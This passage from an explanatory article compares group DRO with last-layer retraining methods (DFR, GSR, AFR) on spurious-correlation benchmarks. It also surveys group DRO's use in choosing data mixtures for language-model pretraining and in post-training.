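H is the curvature of the weighted training loss. Suppose the last layer had a single parameter, with a slope of 0.2 for the example's loss, a slope of 0.5 for the group's loss and a curvature of 2. Adding a small weight ε to the example would move the best parameter by −0.1ε, which would lower the group's loss by 0.05ε. This calculation is impractical for a whole ResNet-50, but the complete procedure took between 5 and 15 minutes on one graphics card when applied to only the last layer.

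GSR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. The mean of these four scores, 82.5%, is slightly above the published means for group DRO (82.0%) and DFR (81.5%), though those come from other experiments. The MultiNLI result matters most because refit ERM features had seemed to fall short of group DRO on that dataset. However, GSR's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 79.8%, lower than group DRO's 81.4%.

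The method also tolerates wrong class labels. When Qiao and colleagues mislabeled up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because mislabeled minority examples ended up with weights near zero.

In another test, they removed the minority groups from the data that trained the features, then refit with data that included them:

| Method | Waterbirds | Change from full data | MultiNLI | Change from full data |
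|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no refit | 32.6 | −42.3 | 9.0 | −56.9 |
| DFR | 89.1 | −3.8 | 66.9 | −7.8 |
| GSR | 87.8 | −5.1 | 74.2 | −4.3 |

ERM's score on MultiNLI barely changed when Kirichenko and colleagues removed minority groups, so the two teams probably removed different examples. The drops of four to eight points after refitting suggest that minority examples improve the features, but ERM already gets that benefit when those examples appear at their natural frequency. The result is a good reason to keep rare examples in the training set, though it doesn't show that they need extra weight.

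### What each method requires

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Whole training set | Validation set | About the same as ERM, but a full run for every setting |
| Group subsampling | Whole training set | Validation set | Usually less than ERM, but a full run for every setting |
| DFR | Validation set | Validation set | ERM plus brief refits |
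| Class-balanced refit | None | None | ERM plus one brief refit |
| SELF | None | Half of the validation set | ERM plus brief refits |
| AFR | None | Validation set, or a small part of it | ERM plus about 6% |
| GSR | Half of the validation set | The other half | ERM plus 5 to 15 minutes |

On Waterbirds, this comes to 5,994 group labels for group DRO and 1,199 for DFR. Group DRO and group subsampling are also the only methods in the table that need minority examples while the model is learning its features. The other methods can use them later, to train the last layer.

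### When to train the whole network with group DRO

Group DRO is easiest to justify when every training example already has a group label, such as the region of a satellite image or the source of a document. It then requires only a small change to the training code and no second stage. But the same labels also allow practitioners to subsample the groups, or to set aside part of the training data and apply group DRO to the last layer alone, which worked at least as well in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

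A robust loss is also useful when minority examples are scarce. If there are only 56 waterbirds on land, setting some aside to refit the last layer leaves fewer for learning the features, and refitting on images the network has already learned works poorly. LaBonte and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit on the original training data changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points on all four datasets. Group DRO can learn from every minority example in a single stage.

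Group DRO also needs a validation set with group labels, and a refit of the last layer can use part of that set. The refit may not need many minority examples. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of minority examples in the refit, the first quarter brought two thirds of the total improvement over ERM, averaged across the benchmarks, though some of this improvement came from balancing the classes. On CelebA, a quarter meant 23 blond men. Without any group-labeled validation data, a class-balanced refit is probably safer than group DRO, which is then hard to stop at the right time.

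Finally, a small gain may be worth the extra effort, for example in a medical classifier where one more point of accuracy matters. In the comparisons that favored group DRO's features, they beat ERM's by an average of at most two points. Qiao and colleagues also ran a small experiment on colored digits, using a network with about 5,000 parameters, small enough to apply their exact method to every layer. Worst-group accuracy was 94.1% when they used the weights to train the whole network and 91.2% when they used them to train only the last layer. These figures have no error bars, and the whole-network version took about 80 times as long.

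However, Deng and colleagues found no such lead on CelebA, so the gain may not be reliable. Better pretraining has usually improved the features more, and some methods that target the representation directly look more promising. Someone who needs every point of accuracy could train both networks, refit both last layers, and keep the network with the better validation score.

### Group DRO in language models

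Interest in group DRO has moved to language models, where the groups are usually data sources or task types. In pretraining, it is often used to choose the data. DoReMi, a method from 2023, first trains a reference model. As *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) explains, DoReMi then trains a proxy model with group DRO to find weights for the data sources, and those weights set the data mixture for the final model. The objective is the worst excess loss, which is how far the proxy's loss on a source exceeds the reference model's. DoReMi keeps only the data-source weights from the robust training, so the quality of the proxy's features hardly matters.

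*GRAPE* (2025) uses a related objective to give more weight to the target tasks that are improving most slowly. Such weights can be unstable, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) warns that finding a steady mixture may take a large part of the pretraining data. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) applies a regularized version of group DRO directly to continued pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but presents the experiment as preliminary.

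Researchers have also applied group DRO to post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or problem solver. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of the loss on each data source, adds a bonus for sources the model has not seen recently, and trains at each step on the source with the highest total. The method had the best worst-source accuracy in five of six main settings. When used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on human preferences, it raised worst-source accuracy from 76.8% to 79.3% over three runs, compared with drawing the sources equally often. With a 9-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, accuracy on the worst source rose from 77.9% to 84.9%.

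*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, so a problem changes groups as the model improves. A group DRO rule adjusts the weight of each group. The share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion.

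None of these studies appears to refit the last layer of an ordinarily trained model as a control, and no such experiment has turned up elsewhere. The gains could therefore come from better features, a better last layer or both. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) shows that a larger loss weight on mathematics in pretraining can improve both mathematical reasoning and general knowledge, even when the data stay the same. But it does not use group DRO or separate the effect of the features from that of the last layer.

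Group DRO may improve the learned representation more in language models. A model that does badly on mathematics may lack a skill, not just rely on a shortcut, and a new last layer cannot supply reasoning steps that the earlier layers don't carry out. Language models also tend to be trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so training may end before the effect of loss weights fades. On the other hand, extensive pretraining might leave even less for a robust loss to add to the features. The evidence that group DRO barely improves the representation comes mainly from image and text classifiers such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which are far smaller than the language models in these experiments, so the finding may not carry over.
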